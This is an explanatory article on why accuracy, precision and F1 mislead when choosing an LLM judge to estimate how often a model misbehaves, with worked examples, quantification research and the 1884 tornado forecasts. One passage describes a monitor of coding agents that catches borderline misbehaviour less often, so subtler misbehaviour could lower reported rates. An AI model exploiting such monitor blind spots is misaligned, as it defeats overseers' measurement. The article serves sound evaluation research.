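# Why accuracy, precision and F1 mislead when choosing a classifier to estimate how often a behaviour occurs

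## What does it mean to estimate a rate with a classifier?

Developers of large language models describe a model's behaviour largely in rates, such as the share of coding tasks it passes or the share of its replies that break a content policy. Nobody can read enough responses by hand to measure these rates for every new model, so developers use a classifier, which sorts each response into one of two classes. The classifier is usually a second language model with written instructions, but it can also be a smaller model trained for the purpose or a human annotator. In each case, it is usually called a judge.

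Judges make mistakes, and those mistakes affect the published rate. Developers therefore test candidate judges before relying on one, and commonly compare them by accuracy, precision or F1, scores long used in machine learning. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper from Meta, that these are the wrong scores for choosing a judge to estimate a rate. All three change with class imbalance, when one outcome is much more common than the other in the test data. Precision and F1 also depend on which outcome the evaluator names the positive class, meaning the outcome to be detected. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of a judge's success rates on the two classes.

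The true rate, x, also called prevalence, is the share of responses that actually show the behaviour. Developers want to know x, but they publish the reported rate, q, which is the share of responses that the judge labels as showing the behaviour.

### From prompts to a published figure

An evaluator runs the model on each prompt in a benchmark. The judge checks each response against a policy or marking scheme and returns a yes or a no. The evaluator then divides the number of yeses by the number of responses. The result is a violation rate if yes means "this breaks the policy", and a pass rate if yes means "this solves the task" or "this is acceptable".

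In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues followed this procedure on an unusually large scale. They sampled real ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, labelled only that reply, using a fixed grading prompt for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they counted 36.5 harassment violations per 100,000 simulated replies. After the release, they graded real GPT-5.4 traffic the same way and got 63.4 per 100,000.

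Both of those numbers are values of q. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the rates come from measurement procedures that they have validated but that may be imperfect. Comparing the forecast with the outcome tests the simulation well but reveals little about whether the graders are accurate. If the graders wrongly flagged harmless sarcasm as harassment, both numbers would rise, and they could agree perfectly while being too high.

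OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports both a violation rate and a pass rate. For the violation rate, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in conversations typical of recent traffic and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns would be marked as potentially violating its harassment policy, before any safeguard outside the model took effect. For the pass rate, OpenAI ran the model on deliberately difficult harassment prompts and scored 0.822 of the responses as not unsafe. The card does not name the grader used for the pass rate, but an addendum to OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 system card attributes the same metric to "LLM-based grading models".

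A pass rate of 0.822 leaves 17.8% failures, more than 300 times the 0.056% (arithmetic from OpenAI's two figures). The two figures are compatible because OpenAI built the difficult set around cases that its existing models were handling badly. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, and repeats this warning in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A true rate always belongs to a particular set of responses. For anyone choosing a judge, this means that the same behaviour, under the same policy, can be fairly common in one set and extremely rare in another.

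### Testing the judge on a golden set

To measure how often a judge errs, an evaluator needs responses whose correct labels are already known. Collot and colleagues call a collection of prompts, responses and trusted labels a golden set. Each candidate judge labels the whole set without access to the trusted labels. The evaluator scores each judge by comparing its labels with the trusted ones, then uses the highest-scoring judge to label the benchmark responses, which have no trusted labels. This method assumes that a judge's error rates on the golden set carry over to the benchmark responses.

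Every response in a golden set falls into one of four cells, because there are two true classes and two possible labels. The reference judge is a hypothetical classifier that correctly labels 90% of violations and 95% of harmless responses. The golden set in this example has 1,000 responses, including 20 violations, and "violation" is the positive class.

| | Judge labels "violation" | Judge labels "no violation" | Total |
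|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 18 true positives (TP) | 2 false negatives (FN), or misses | 20 |
| No violation | 49 false positives (FP), or false alarms | 931 true negatives (TN) | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Every basic measure is a ratio of these cells. The values in the last column are calculated for the invented judge, not measured in an experiment.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Reference judge |
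|---|---|---|---|
| True rate (x), prevalence | Share of responses that really are positive | (TP + FN) / all | 20/1,000 = 2.0% |
| Reported rate (q) | Share of responses that the judge labels positive | (TP + FP) / all | 67/1,000 = 6.7% |
| Sensitivity, recall, true-positive rate | Share of real positives that the judge labels positive | TP / (TP + FN) | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Specificity, true-negative rate | Share of real negatives that the judge labels negative | TN / (TN + FP) | 931/980 = 0.95 |
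| False-positive rate | One minus specificity | FP / (FP + TN) | 49/980 = 0.05 |
| Precision | Share of the judge's positive labels that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 18/67 = 26.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of all labels that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 949/1,000 = 94.9% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 36/87 = 0.41 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays closer to the smaller of the two than an ordinary average does. The reference judge has low precision, so its F1 is only 0.41, while the ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 0.58.

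This judge estimates a violation rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%, even though its two success rates look decent. The overestimate comes from the size of the harmless group. The judge wrongly flags 5% of the 980 harmless responses, which produces 49 false alarms, compared with 18 correct detections. It also misses two violations, so its total count is 47 too high.

False alarms of this sort appear in published results. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, the pass rate on difficult hate prompts fell to 0.868, from 0.943 for the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content, and such translations do not violate its policies. A reader who saw only the two pass rates would have concluded that the new model handled hate worse.

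### Why golden sets are lopsided

Ideally, a golden set would hold about as many positives as negatives, so that the evaluator could measure both kinds of error about equally well. Collot and colleagues give several reasons why this seldom happens. An evaluator who is still collecting responses does not know their labels yet, and so cannot collect equal numbers of each. Rare behaviours also take a lot of work to find. The evaluator has to repeat that search for every model, because a judge may err in different ways on each and a good golden set therefore needs responses from several.

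Another part of the GPT-5.5 card shows how large a search for positives can get. OpenAI runs a monitor over the work of its internal coding agents and grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. In a test on recent internal work, the monitor assigned severity 3 to 0.01% of cases. OpenAI checked the monitor on 21 real transcripts that it had itself labelled as severity 3. Going by the 0.01% figure, a random search would have to cover about 210,000 transcripts to find 21, though this is only a rough guide because 0.01% is the rate the monitor reported, which may differ from the true rate. The monitor's recall was 97.6% on the 21 transcripts, but 69% on 63 others that OpenAI considered borderline cases of severity 3. The choice of positives therefore matters as well as their number, because a golden set full of blatant violations will overstate a judge's recall.

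Some methods make rare cases easier to find. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling because plain sampling may rarely produce a harmful output. They sample more heavily from the region where harmful outputs are likely, then reweight the results. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out conversations worth evaluating. Such tools save labelling effort, but they can leave a golden set with only the kinds of violation that the search tool could recognise. If a judge misses the same kinds of violation as the search tool, its measured sensitivity will then be too high.

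In the reference example, an evaluator could balance the set after labelling by keeping the 20 violations and drawing 20 harmless responses, but that would discard 960 of the 1,000 labels, all of them paid for. Adding positives instead, by copying them or finding more, produces a set that no longer resembles the responses it came from. Most evaluators keep the imbalanced set. Collot and colleagues' own golden set for safety violations had 8.3% positives.

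This matters because the scores depend on the mix of classes. On a golden set with 500 violations and 500 harmless responses, the reference judge would produce 450 true positives and only 25 false alarms. Its precision would be 94.7% instead of 26.9%, even though the judge itself had not changed.

### Single responses and pairs

So far the judge has labelled each response on its own, which is called pointwise evaluation. In pairwise evaluation, the judge sees two responses side by side and picks one, typically the better. This removes the imbalance, because every pair contains one winner and one loser, and if the evaluator shuffles the order, the right answer is "the first" about half the time. Collot and colleagues accept accuracy as a suitable score for pairwise evaluation and do not extend their criticism to it.

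Williams and colleagues used a test of this kind alongside their rate estimates. They gave a GPT-5.4 judge two versions of a coding agent's final turn in random order, one real and one with simulated tool responses, and asked it to pick the real one. With their best simulator, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time. We can interpret this figure without knowing the prevalence, because guessing gives 50%.

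Pairwise judging cannot measure how often a behaviour occurs, because one response in each pair wins even if both break the policy. To estimate how often a model harasses people, an evaluator has to label responses one at a time, which brings back the class imbalance.

### What the count is for

People use a reported rate to state a level ("2% of replies break the policy"), to measure the gap between two models, or to rank several models. A judge can be good enough for one of these uses and useless for another. The GPT-5.5 card's results on difficult harassment prompts can be used in all three ways. The level for GPT-5.5 is 0.822, which is 3.2 percentage points above GPT-5.4 Thinking at 0.790. GPT-5.2 Thinking is at 0.810 and GPT-5.1 Thinking at 0.706, so the order from best to worst is GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1.

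Comparing or ranking models by their rates makes sense only if the same judge labelled every model's responses under the same rules. OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that readers should not generally compare its newest scores with those in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets change.

Suppose the reference judge labels 1,000 responses from a second model, whose true violation rate is 4%. It finds 36 of the 40 violations and wrongly flags 48 of the other 960 responses, so the reported rate is 8.4%. The reported rates for the two models, 6.7% and 8.4%, are both far too high, but they rank the models correctly, and the gap between them is 1.7 points, close to the true gap of 2. Their ratio is still misleading, because the true rate doubles while the reported rate rises by only a quarter.

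Williams and colleagues' forecasts could also get the direction of a change right but the level wrong, and they scored the two separately. For hateful content from GPT-5.4, they forecast 25.1 violations per 100,000 replies, and the production figure was 39.0. That forecast was much too low, but it correctly predicted a rise over the previous model. For harassment, they predicted a slight fall, but the reported rate rose. The same graders labelled both sides of each comparison, so these misses are better evidence of error in the simulation than in the judge.

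Ranking is the least demanding of the three uses. The reference judge puts the two models in the right order on average, but chance can still reverse the order in a single run. With 1,000 responses per model, this would happen in about 7% of runs, compared with well under 1% if every label were correct (calculated for this example using a normal approximation). False alarms add noise to both counts and narrow the gap between them, so an evaluator needs more responses to be as confident in the order as they would be with correct labels.

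## How do a classifier's mistakes change the rate it reports?

A judge labels both the real violations it catches and the harmless responses it flags by mistake as violations. The reported rate is the share of all responses that fall in either group, so we can calculate it from the true rate and the judge's error rates.

Suppose that a share x of all responses are real violations. The judge catches a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity, which adds sensitivity · x to the reported rate. The remaining responses, a share of 1 − x, are harmless, and the judge flags a fraction of these equal to one minus its specificity. The reported rate is therefore:

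q = sensitivity · x + (1 − specificity) · (1 − x)

The reference judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so if the true rate is x, the reported rate is q = 0.90x + 0.05(1 − x), or 0.05 + 0.85x. When the true rate is 2%, the reported rate is 6.7%, matching the 67 labels out of 1,000 in the earlier table. When the true rate is 80%, the reported rate is 73%. The judge therefore overestimates how often a rare behaviour occurs and underestimates how often a common one does. The 0.85 multiplier also shrank the true 2-point gap between the two models in the last section to 1.7 points.

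This applies to any classifier, not only language models. In *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, Tasche (2016) gives the same formula and notes that practitioners have used it to adjust counts since at least the 1960s. In *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning*, Kloos, Karch and colleagues (2023) illustrate it with satellite images of a small city where 100 of 1,000 houses have solar panels. Their hypothetical classifier correctly labels 98% of the roofs with panels and 97% of the roofs without. It counts 98 real installations and 27 false ones, so its total of 125 is 25% too high.

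A larger sample reduces chance variation but doesn't shrink this error in the rate. In a city with 10,000 houses and 1,000 installations, the classifier still counts 1,250. For the reference judge at a true rate of 2%, the standard deviation of the reported rate is about 0.7 points on 1,000 responses and about 0.07 points on 100,000 (calculated from Kloos and colleagues' variance formula). An evaluator who ran the larger test and published the usual 95% margin of error would report 6.7%, plus or minus 0.14 points, which is far above the true rate of 2%.

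### Where the mistakes cancel

Subtracting x from the reported rate gives the error. FPR stands for the false-positive rate, and FNR for the false-negative rate, which is the share of real positives that the judge misses (one minus sensitivity):

q − x = FPR · (1 − x) − FNR · x

The first term is the false alarms and the second is the misses, each as a share of all responses. For the reference judge at a true rate of 2%, false alarms are 4.9% and misses are 0.2%, which gives the overestimate of 4.7 points seen earlier. At a true rate of 80%, false alarms are 1% and misses are 8%, so the reported rate is 7 points too low.

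The count is right when the two terms are equal, however large they are. For a judge with fixed error rates, this happens at only one true rate, which we find by setting the error to zero:

x* = FPR / (FPR + FNR)

For the reference judge, x* is 0.05 / 0.15, or one third. The table compares this judge with a second invented one, which mislabels 10% of each class. All the figures follow from the formula for q.

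| True rate (x) | Reference judge reports | Judge with 10% error on each class reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The second judge's mistakes cancel out on a balanced golden set. On 500 violations and 500 harmless responses, it catches 450 violations and raises 50 false alarms, so it reports 500 violations, the correct total. An evaluator who compared only the totals would think that the judge counts perfectly. On ordinary traffic with a true rate of 2%, the same judge would report 11.6%, almost six times as high.

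For every judge that makes mistakes, there is a true rate, x*, at which its reported rate is correct. Tasche plots the size of the error against the true rate and shows that it grows linearly in both directions from x*. He also proves that the error never exceeds the larger of FPR and FNR. For the judge with 10% errors, this guarantees a reported rate within 10 percentage points of the true rate, but that margin is five times the true rate when the true rate is 2%.

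This matters most when the rate changes over time. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) describes a model that predicts from a virus's genetic sequence whether it resists an antibody treatment. When resistance is rising, counting the model's predictions gives too low a figure, because resistance was less common in the training data, and when resistance is falling, the count is too high. The reference judge has the same problem on either side of the rate at which its errors cancel. Its count is exact when the true rate is one third, but if the true rate rose to one half, its count would be 47.5%, understating the rise.

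### Why rare behaviours depend on specificity

The error formula multiplies each error rate by the size of the group in which that error can happen. When 2% of responses are violations, the harmless group is 49 times as large as the violating group, so specificity determines most of the error. When 80% are violations, there are four responses the judge could miss for each one it could wrongly flag, so sensitivity matters more.

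Improving the reference judge's specificity and sensitivity separately shows how each affects the reported rate. When the true rate is 2%, raising specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the reported rate from 6.7% to 2.8%. Raising sensitivity from 0.90 to 1.00 instead increases it to 6.9%. The estimate gets slightly worse even though the judge makes fewer mistakes, because the misses had offset a few of the false alarms. When the true rate is 80%, perfect sensitivity raises the reported rate from 73% to 81%, while the better specificity lowers it to 72.2%.

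In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in medical testing. They simulated nine true rates between 0.1% and 99.9% and varied the test's sensitivity and specificity. The gap between the observed and true rates depended mainly on specificity at the lowest true rates, mainly on sensitivity at the highest, and on the trade-off between the two in the middle.

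A survey of blood donors in Melbourne in late 2020 looked for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. The test had found antibodies in 97 of 102 samples from people known to have been infected, and in 3 of 800 samples taken before the pandemic, so its sensitivity was 95.1% and its specificity 99.6%. In the survey, 77 of 4,799 samples tested positive. At those error rates, about 18 of the 77 would be false positives, and the test would have missed only about three real cases (calculated from these figures). So almost a quarter of the positives could be false even with an excellent test. A few samples can also change the estimate a lot. If six of the 800 older samples had tested positive instead of three, the expected number of false positives would have been about 36, nearly half the total.

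Rates in AI evaluations can be far lower than this. OpenAI estimated a rate of 0.056% for harassment by GPT-5.5 in typical traffic. If that were the true rate, a judge that caught every violation but also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless replies would report 0.156%, nearly three times the true rate.

A very low reported rate, q, still limits how many false alarms the judge can have raised, because every false alarm counts towards q. When Williams and colleagues' graders flagged 36.5 simulated replies per 100,000 for harassment, their false-positive rate on the simulated replies was at most about 0.04%. We can't tell from this count how many of the 36.5 were real violations, or how many violations the graders missed.

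Kuh and colleagues also show that if a judge is better than guessing, its expected reported rate lies between one minus its specificity and its sensitivity. For the reference judge, this range is 5% to 90%, so even a model that never broke the policy would get a violation rate of about 5%.

The size of the error does not depend on which outcome the evaluator calls positive. If the reference judge reports 6.7% violations when the true rate is 2%, it also reports 93.3% harmless replies when the true rate is 98%. Both errors are 4.7 points, with opposite signs.

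### Quantification, the study of counting with classifiers

Quantification is the task of estimating how common each class is in a set of unlabelled items. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, proposed treating it as separate from classification. He wanted to estimate figures such as the number of news articles about terrorism each month, where nobody needs to know whether a particular article has the right label. He called the obvious method "classify and count", which means running the classifier on every item and counting the positives. Developers do this when they publish a judge's reported rate. Forman continued this work in *Quantifying trends accurately despite classifier error and class imbalance* (2006). His *Quantifying counts and costs via classification* (2008) warns that imperfect classification can substantially bias an estimate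 of prevalence.

The 2005 paper opens with a classifier that Forman trained on 100 positive and 100 negative examples. It reached an F1 of nearly 90% on held-out parts of the training data. When he varied the share of positives in the test set, the classifier consistently overestimated or underestimated that share as the share moved away from half. Forman concluded that accurate classification is sufficient but not necessary for an accurate count, because a mediocre classifier can count correctly if its false positives balance its false negatives.

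In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 responses are violations. Judge A misses 10 of them and raises 40 false alarms, so it reports a rate of 23%. Judge B misses 80 and raises 80 false alarms. B makes more than three times as many mistakes as A, but it reports the correct rate of 20% because its misses and false alarms cancel out. B would be the better choice for someone who wanted only the count for this one model.

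B loses that advantage when the judges are used on models with different true rates. With the same error rates, at a true rate of 5%, A reports 9.5% and B reports 12.5%. At a true rate of 60%, A reports 59% and B only 40%. B was right the first time because its false positives and false negatives happened to cancel out at that true rate. A worse classifier can therefore give a better count on one set and still be badly wrong on the next.

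Forman rejects the idea of fixing this by making the judge stricter or more lenient until its two kinds of mistake balance, because the balance depends on the share of positives in the set the judge will label, which is unknown. His experiments on 21 text-classification tasks support this. With 20% positives in the test set, adding training examples did not make the classify-and-count estimate converge on 20%. The method performed best when about 30% of the training examples were positive, so matching the training data to the test set would not have fixed the problem either.

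Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani (2021) make a more general argument against classify and count in *LeQua@CLEF2022*, which announced a competition in quantification. They cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that someone with limited information should solve the problem at hand directly, without solving a harder, more general problem as an intermediate step. Here, the harder problem is labelling every item correctly. They also report that earlier competitions in analysing the sentiment of tweets included quantification tasks, but nearly all the entrants used classify and count and focused on improving sentiment analysis or picking the best classifier. Developers take the same approach when they choose a judge by its classification scores and then publish its raw count.

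### How large the error gets in practice

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, measured the effect using Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They removed the three-star reviews and estimated what share of the rest were positive, meaning four or five stars. They trained classifiers on sets of 5,000 reviews, of which 2% to 98% were positive, and applied them to samples of 500 reviews, of which 0% to 100% were positive. They tested each method on 60,500 samples.

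The table shows the average size of the error in percentage points. The shift is the difference between the share of positives in the training data and in the test sample. Where a cell has two numbers, they are the results for shifts in opposite directions. The SLD method starts from the classifier's probabilities and repeatedly adjusts them and the estimated share of positives until the two agree.

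| Shift in the share of positives | Classify and count | SLD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 points | 4.7 / 4.8 | 1.5 / 1.7 |
| 30 points | 9.1 / 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 50 points | 16.6 / 16.7 | 2.4 / 2.9 |
| 80 points | 35.5 | 3.0 / 4.9 |
| 100 points | 73.7 / 74.2 | 0.1 / 1.6 |

The error of classify and count roughly doubles as the shift grows from 10 points to 30, and it keeps growing with larger shifts. The last row is an extreme case because it includes classifiers trained on data with only 2% positives and then tested on samples that were all positive. These classifiers had few positives to learn from, which makes the error worse. The rows for small shifts are a better guide to everyday use.

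These classifiers learned from their training data how common positives were, whereas a language model prompted with written instructions has no comparable training set for the task. The prompted model still has a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate on any given set of responses, and these determine the prevalence at which its errors cancel out. Rewording the instructions to make the model stricter changes that prevalence, usually by trading false negatives for false positives.

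González and colleagues drew the reviews at random within each class, so the positive reviews in every sample were of the same kind as those in training. This keeps a classifier's sensitivity and specificity roughly constant while the true rate changes, which is also assumed in calculating the rate at which false positives and false negatives cancel. In real data, the mix of cases within a class may change. They give the example of ecologists who group many species of plankton into a few broad classes. Often a class grows because only one of its species has grown, and the classifier may be better or worse at recognising that species. Something similar could happen with OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents, which caught borderline cases less often than clear ones. If misbehaviour became subtler without becoming rarer, the rate reported by the monitor would fall.

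### When an unadjusted count can be good enough

Some researchers have argued that a classifier trained specifically for counting needs no later adjustment. Tasche examined this claim in a simplified model where each item has a single score, the scores of each class follow a bell curve, and 25% of the training items are positive. One classifier he considered has equal error rates on the two classes, which minimises the worst possible error. With his settings, it misclassifies about 16% of each class and would report a rate of 33% when the true rate is 25%. Another uses a stricter threshold, chosen to make the count exactly right at 25%, but would report 41% when the true rate is 50%. Both reported rates are calculated from his model.

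He partly defends raw counts, saying they can work if the classifier counts correctly on the training data and the true rate is the same, or nearly the same, in the new data. He considers the possible uses "rather limited". A developer who follows one model on steady traffic might meet these conditions, but one who compares models with very different violation rates, or takes a judge from difficult test prompts to ordinary conversations, does not. González and colleagues also point out that if the share of positives never changed, we could report the share in the labelled data and skip the classifier.

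Training a better classifier can be worthwhile even when only the total matters, because it can reduce the chance variation in estimates that already allow for the classifier's errors. Tasche (2021) makes this case in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*. He quotes and answers an objection by Esuli, Sebastiani and Abbasi, who pointed out in 2010 that F1 falls as the sum of false positives and false negatives grows, whereas a score for counting should depend on the difference between them. Tasche measures a classifier's quality by the probability that it scores a random positive above a random negative. For samples of 100 items with a true rate of 20%, his formula gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points when that probability is 76%, 5.7 points when it is 92%, and about 4 points when the classifier is almost perfect.

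So extra accuracy helps, although most of the gain comes from replacing a poor classifier with a decent one. Tasche cautions that his results apply only when the training and test sets are both large, and a golden set with 20 violations is not large. His argument also doesn't justify publishing q without adjusting it, because even with a more accurate judge, q will be wrong whenever the remaining false alarms and misses don't cancel out.

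## Why can accuracy favour a classifier that misses almost every case?

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right. A judge's correct detections make up sensitivity · x of all responses, and its correct "no violation" labels make up specificity · (1 − x), so:

accuracy = x · sensitivity + (1 − x) · specificity

For the reference judge at a true rate of 2%, accuracy is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.95, or 94.9%, and nearly all of it comes from the harmless responses. An extra percentage point of specificity raises accuracy by 0.98 points, while an extra point of sensitivity raises it by only 0.02, so a point of specificity counts as much as 49 points of sensitivity. An evaluator who chooses by accuracy will therefore accept missing a much larger share of real violations in return for a slightly lower false-alarm rate.

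### The judge that never flags anything

Suppose a judge labels every response "no violation". Its sensitivity is 90 points lower than the reference judge's, which lowers its accuracy by 1.8 points, but its specificity is 5 points higher, which raises its accuracy by 4.9 points. Its accuracy is therefore 98%, about 3 points higher than the reference judge's, even though its estimated violation rate is 0% for every model.

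The order depends on how many violations the golden set contains. All the figures in the table follow from the formula.

| Violations in the golden set | Accuracy of the reference judge | Accuracy of the never-flag judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 2% | 94.9% | 98.0% |
| 5.3% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% |

The never-flag judge is wrong only about the violations. Compared with it, another judge gains one correct answer for each violation it catches and loses one for each false alarm. It therefore has the higher accuracy only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, which means its precision is above 50%. On the original golden set, the reference judge has 18 true positives and 49 false positives, so its accuracy is lower. Its accuracy becomes higher than the never-flag judge's once violations exceed about 5.3% of the set (0.05 /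 0.95). For example, adding 40 violations to the original 1,000 responses would put the reference judge ahead, at 94.7% to 94.2%, without any change to either judge.

On a real golden set, a judge that never flags anything can have higher accuracy than judges that do. In the safety golden set that Collot and colleagues used, 8.3% of the responses were violations, so a judge that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of 91.7%. The two real judges they compared on it had accuracies of 85% and 90%.

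The same problem affects pass rates when most responses pass, because a judge that passes everything is then highly accurate. If the reference judge's sensitivity and specificity applied to passes, it would be less accurate than that judge once the true pass rate exceeded about 90.5%.

A judge that rarely flags anything is harder to spot than one that never does. Suppose a judge catches 10% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses. At a true rate of 2%, its accuracy is 98.1%, higher than that of either of the other two judges, though it misses 18 of every 20 violations. The measured rate would be 0.3% for this model and 0.5% for a model with a true rate of 4%. With 1,000 responses per model, that is about three flags against five. The judge would tie the two models or put them in the wrong order in roughly 30% of runs, if we treat the flags as rare, independent events.

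Favouring the never-flag judge, as accuracy does, is sometimes reasonable. At a true rate of 2%, its estimate of 0% is 2 points too low, while the reference judge's 6.7% is 4.7 points too high. The never-flag judge gives the closer estimate at any true rate below about 4.3%. But it can't be used to compare models, because it reports 0% for all of them. The reference judge multiplies the true gap between two models by 0.85, which is its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. An extra point of sensitivity therefore preserves as much of the gap as an extra point of specificity, whereas accuracy at a true rate of 2% gives specificity 49 times the weight of sensitivity.

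Collot and colleagues simulated how choosing a judge by accuracy affects the ranking of models. They chose judges using golden sets with different shares of positives, then checked how many pairs of models each chosen judge put in the right order. The loss relative to the best available judge was more than twice as large for golden sets with 0.5% to 5% positives as for those with 30% to 70%.

### The tornado forecasts of 1884

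Meteorologists argued about this problem in the nineteenth century. In March 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began forecasting twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. He published three months of results that July. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of the dispute that followed, pools them into one table.

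| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could have been right 98.2% of the time by always forecasting "no tornado", without studying the weather. He called it a "serious fallacy" to treat forecasting a tornado and forecasting none as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen made the same comparison in 1893.

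Finley had written that forecasts of unfavourable conditions also required careful study. Some of them probably did, but accuracy counts a difficult "no tornado" forecast the same as one for a district with no prospect of a storm. According to CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, some districts scored 100% for all three months. A district with no tornadoes and no tornado forecasts would get that score automatically.

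If we treat Finley as a judge, his sensitivity was 55% and his specificity 97.4%, with a true rate of 1.8% (calculated from the table). He was less accurate than a forecaster who never predicted a tornado, because his 72 false alarms outnumbered his 28 correct warnings. His forecasts were still more useful, since they covered more than half of the tornadoes. But they gave a poor count, because he forecast 100 tornadoes and 51 occurred. Finley admitted that reports from his 800 or so stations were incomplete, so the "true" column was also uncertain, and some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

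Critics soon proposed other scores, including one that the philosopher C. S. Peirce published in November 1884, equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus one.

### What accuracy guarantees about a count

High accuracy does limit how wrong a reported rate can be. False alarms and misses, each as a share of all responses, add up to one minus accuracy. The error in the rate is the difference between those two shares, which can't be larger than their sum. A judge with 95% accuracy on a set of responses therefore gives a rate within 5 percentage points of the true rate on that set.

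Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that the error can be as large as this limit allows. They use the term agreement, written r, for the share of responses on which the judge's label matches the true one, which is the same as accuracy in this setting. Their Proposition 2 has two parts:

- If x ≤ r, a judge with agreement r can report a rate that is too high by 1 − r.
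- If 1 − x ≤ r, a judge with agreement r can report a rate that is too low by 1 − r.

The proof considers cases where all of the judge's mistakes are of the same type, so none cancel out. The overcount is largest when every mistake is a false alarm. The condition x ≤ r ensures that there are enough harmless responses for this many false alarms. The undercount is largest when every mistake is a miss, which requires violations to make up at least 1 − r of the responses.

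These conditions matter when a behaviour is rare. At a true rate of 2%, a judge with 94.9% accuracy makes mistakes on 5.1% of responses. Misses can make up at most 2% of responses, because only 2% are violations, so false alarms must make up at least 3.1%. Any judge with this accuracy therefore reports a rate between 3.1% and 7.1% (our arithmetic). That is an overcount of 1.1 to 5.1 percentage points, and we can't tell from accuracy alone where in that range a judge falls.

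Comparisons between models have a wider margin of error, because the judge might overcount for one model and undercount for the other. Dorner and colleagues conclude that a judge with agreement of r on every model is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only when their true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 95% agreement, that is 10 percentage points. The best models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner and colleagues say that a guarantee would require more than 99% agreement on each model.

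Their margin covers behaviours of any frequency, but a reversal can also happen when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge is 95% accurate on two models with true violation rates of 2% and 4%. For the first model, it catches every violation and wrongly flags another 5% of responses, so it reports 7%. For the second, it misses every violation and wrongly flags 1% of responses, so it reports 1%. The first model's reported rate is seven times the second's, although its true rate is half as high.

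The margin also applies to reported rates. If two of them differ by more than 2(1 − r), the true rates must be in the same order, leaving aside chance variation. On OpenAI's difficult harassment prompts, GPT-5.5's pass rate was 1.2 points higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking's. Accuracy alone would guarantee that order only if the grader were right on more than 99.4% of each model's responses. GPT-5.1 Thinking was 8.4 points behind the next-lowest model, so accuracy above 95.8% would confirm that it came last (our arithmetic from OpenAI's figures).

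This is a worst case, and most judges will do better. A judge that is better than guessing and has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model ranks the models correctly on average, however small the gap between them. The reference judge does this with an accuracy of only about 95%. But accuracy doesn't show whether a judge's error rates are the same for each model, and Dorner and colleagues give examples in which a judge reverses or scrambles a ranking. The evaluator needs to measure both error rates on responses from each model.

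### Does correcting for chance help?

A judge could also reach high accuracy by guessing. If it flagged 2% of responses at random when the true rate was 2%, it would be right 96.1% of the time (0.02² + 0.98²), which is again more accurate than the reference judge. On average it would report the correct rate for this model, but it would also report 2% for every other model, whatever its true rate. Dorner and colleagues use a judge of this kind to prove that high agreement and a correct count are possible together even when the labels contain no information.

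Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

To calculate p_e, we keep the share of positive labels that each rater gives but assume that the two sets of labels are unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

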